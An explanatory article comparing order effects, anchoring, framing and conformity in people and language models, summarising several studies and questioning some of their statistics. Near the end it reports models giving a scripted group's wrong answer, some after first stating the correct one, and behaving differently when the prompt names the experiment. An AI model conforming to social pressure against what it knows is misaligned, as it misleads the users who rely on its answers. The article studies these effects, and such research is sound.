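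In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted the experiment for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two job candidates in each of 200 pairs were described with the same six adjectives, three good and three bad, but one list began with the good ones and the other with the bad ones. When GPT-4o had to choose whom to interview, it picked the candidate with the good traits first in 65.5% of cases and the other in 31%. Gemini showed no preference. Claude refused to choose every time, pointing out that the candidates had the same characteristics, which is arguably the best answer.

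The result changed when the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5:

| Model | Higher rating with good traits first | Higher rating with good traits last | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

When the ratings differed, all three models usually gave the higher rating to the candidate whose good traits came last. This is a recency effect, whereas Asch found a primacy effect in people. The size of the effect is uncertain because a five-point scale hides small differences. GPT-4o also switched from primacy to recency when the task changed from choosing to rating, so neither effect is a general tendency of the model.

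### Six criminal cases

People and models look more alike when the evidence is complex. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Poland that 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys, had already judged in an earlier study. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, in either order. Participants rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, either once at the end or after each part. These are the average final ratings:

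| Participants | Ratings given | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Both the people and the models gave the last part more weight, although the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. An intermediate rating widened the gap for all of them, and Bessis and colleagues found no significant difference in how much it widened.

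The intermediate rating pushed people's final ratings towards whichever part came last, but it raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part did. Looking only at the difference between orders would make people and GPT-4o appear to respond to an intermediate rating in the same way.

Sticking to an earlier answer can't explain this result either. GPT-4o could see its intermediate rating when it gave the final one. If it had stayed close to that rating, starting with the exonerating part should have lowered the final rating, but it rose. Kumaran and colleagues found that models often keep a visible answer when an adviser disagrees with it, but this may not apply when new evidence arrives.

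### Anchors before and after the information

Wu, Guo and Yiu tested people to see whether their mathematical argument about language models also applied to human memory. In an online experiment with 289 participants, people estimated eight quantities, such as a penguin's top speed. They read an anchor either before or after some background information. The measure differs from the usual anchoring index:

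score = |estimate − anchor| ÷ |true value − anchor|

A lower score means the anchor had a stronger effect, and an estimate equal to the anchor scores 0. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came before the information and 0.68 when it came after. The early anchor therefore had a stronger effect, although the late one was fresher in memory.

Wu, Guo and Yiu report an effect size of d = 0.52, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But their own averages and standard deviations imply a d of about 0.79, and their test statistic implies about 0.76, both above that range. The prediction also relies more on earlier research on people than on language models. Wu, Guo and Yiu used that research to set a scaling constant of 7 to 11, which multiplies a factor of about 0.05 from the decline they measured in models.

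The primacy effect doesn't depend on that prediction and could have other explanations. For example, an anchor that comes first could affect which parts of the background information people notice, as selective accessibility would suggest.

In a second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering a two-digit or a six-digit number. Remembering the longer number strengthened the advantage of early anchors (d = 0.41). The advantage also seemed larger among people with less working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The advantage was 0.61 in the third of participants with the lowest capacity and 0.24 in the third with the highest.

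This last comparison is weak evidence. Each participant saw anchors in only one position, so each third contains two groups of about 29 people, too few to distinguish 0.61 from 0.24. More generally, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures don't reliably show who is more prone to anchoring.

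Memory load may increase primacy in people, but a transformer has no close counterpart to that load. Wu, Guo and Yiu note that people can hold only about four items in working memory and keep them there partly by rehearsing them. A six-digit number in a model's context window stays there without rehearsal.

### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B anchoring questions about real facts and invented commodities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for the real facts, but ranged from 0.90 to 1.01 across six versions of the prompt for the invented commodities, meaning the model almost copied the anchor. Bose used medians because in 3% to 4% of the answers about invented commodities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

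People usually fall between these extremes, and Bose suggests that the model lacks this middle range, in which an anchor partly influences someone with partial knowledge. However, the experiment included no questions on which the model had partial knowledge. Strack and Mussweiler's theory predicts that people who know the true value won't anchor either, and one experiment that Lieder and colleagues cite found this. When a quantity is invented, the anchor is the only clue, so copying it is reasonable. People might copy it too, but Bose did not ask them these questions.

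Other experiments have found partial shifts in models. When a user suggested a T-shirt price in the opening message, the answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini usually moved part of the way towards it. The all-or-nothing pattern may therefore come from Bose's choice of questions rather than from a basic difference between models and people.

Bose also tested whether models behave differently when the prompt names the psychological effect under study, since their training data probably includes descriptions of the classic experiments and their results. Naming the effect made little difference to anchoring but a large difference to framing. When the prompt didn't name the effect, gpt-oss-120B chose the safe option almost every time under both wordings of the disease-outbreak scenario, a gap of 2 percentage points. When the prompt said that this was a framing study, the gap grew to 62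 points, closer to the typical human gap of about 50.

### Memory, revision and social pressure

People carry beliefs from one situation to the next without needing a transcript, whereas a chat model in a fresh context has nothing comparable to carry over. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The system's accuracy differed between tasks, but if people rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some carry-over is sensible, since it was the same system.

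Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Gemma 3 12B made the opposite error in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, overreacting to opposing advice when it couldn't see its first answer. The tasks were very different, since people were learning from a system's successes and failures while the model was reading opposing advice. Still, the contrast suggests that "insufficient adjustment" is a poor general description of models.

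People and models also have different access to their earlier answers. A person may forget an estimate, or misremember it after learning the truth, but usually recalls some of the reasons for it. A model can reread the exact figure if it is still in the text, but the reasoning behind that figure may be gone.

Social pressure shows most clearly how similar answers can have different causes. In another of Asch's experiments, people had to say which of three lines matched a reference line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the answers followed the group. Bose ran a text version with five scripted participants. On the original task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt gave it neither a label nor a personality, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt added the name of the Asch experiment. Some of its replies stated the correct answer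 before overriding it. The model may have been acting out a famous result, or it may have treated the name as an instruction to conform.

Models can also follow a group when the prompt doesn't name the experiment. Without an assigned personality, Llama-3.1-8B never followed the group on Bose's original line task, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. But in Ni and Zou's experiment with factual statements, it usually gave the group's wrong answer, even though it could give the right one.
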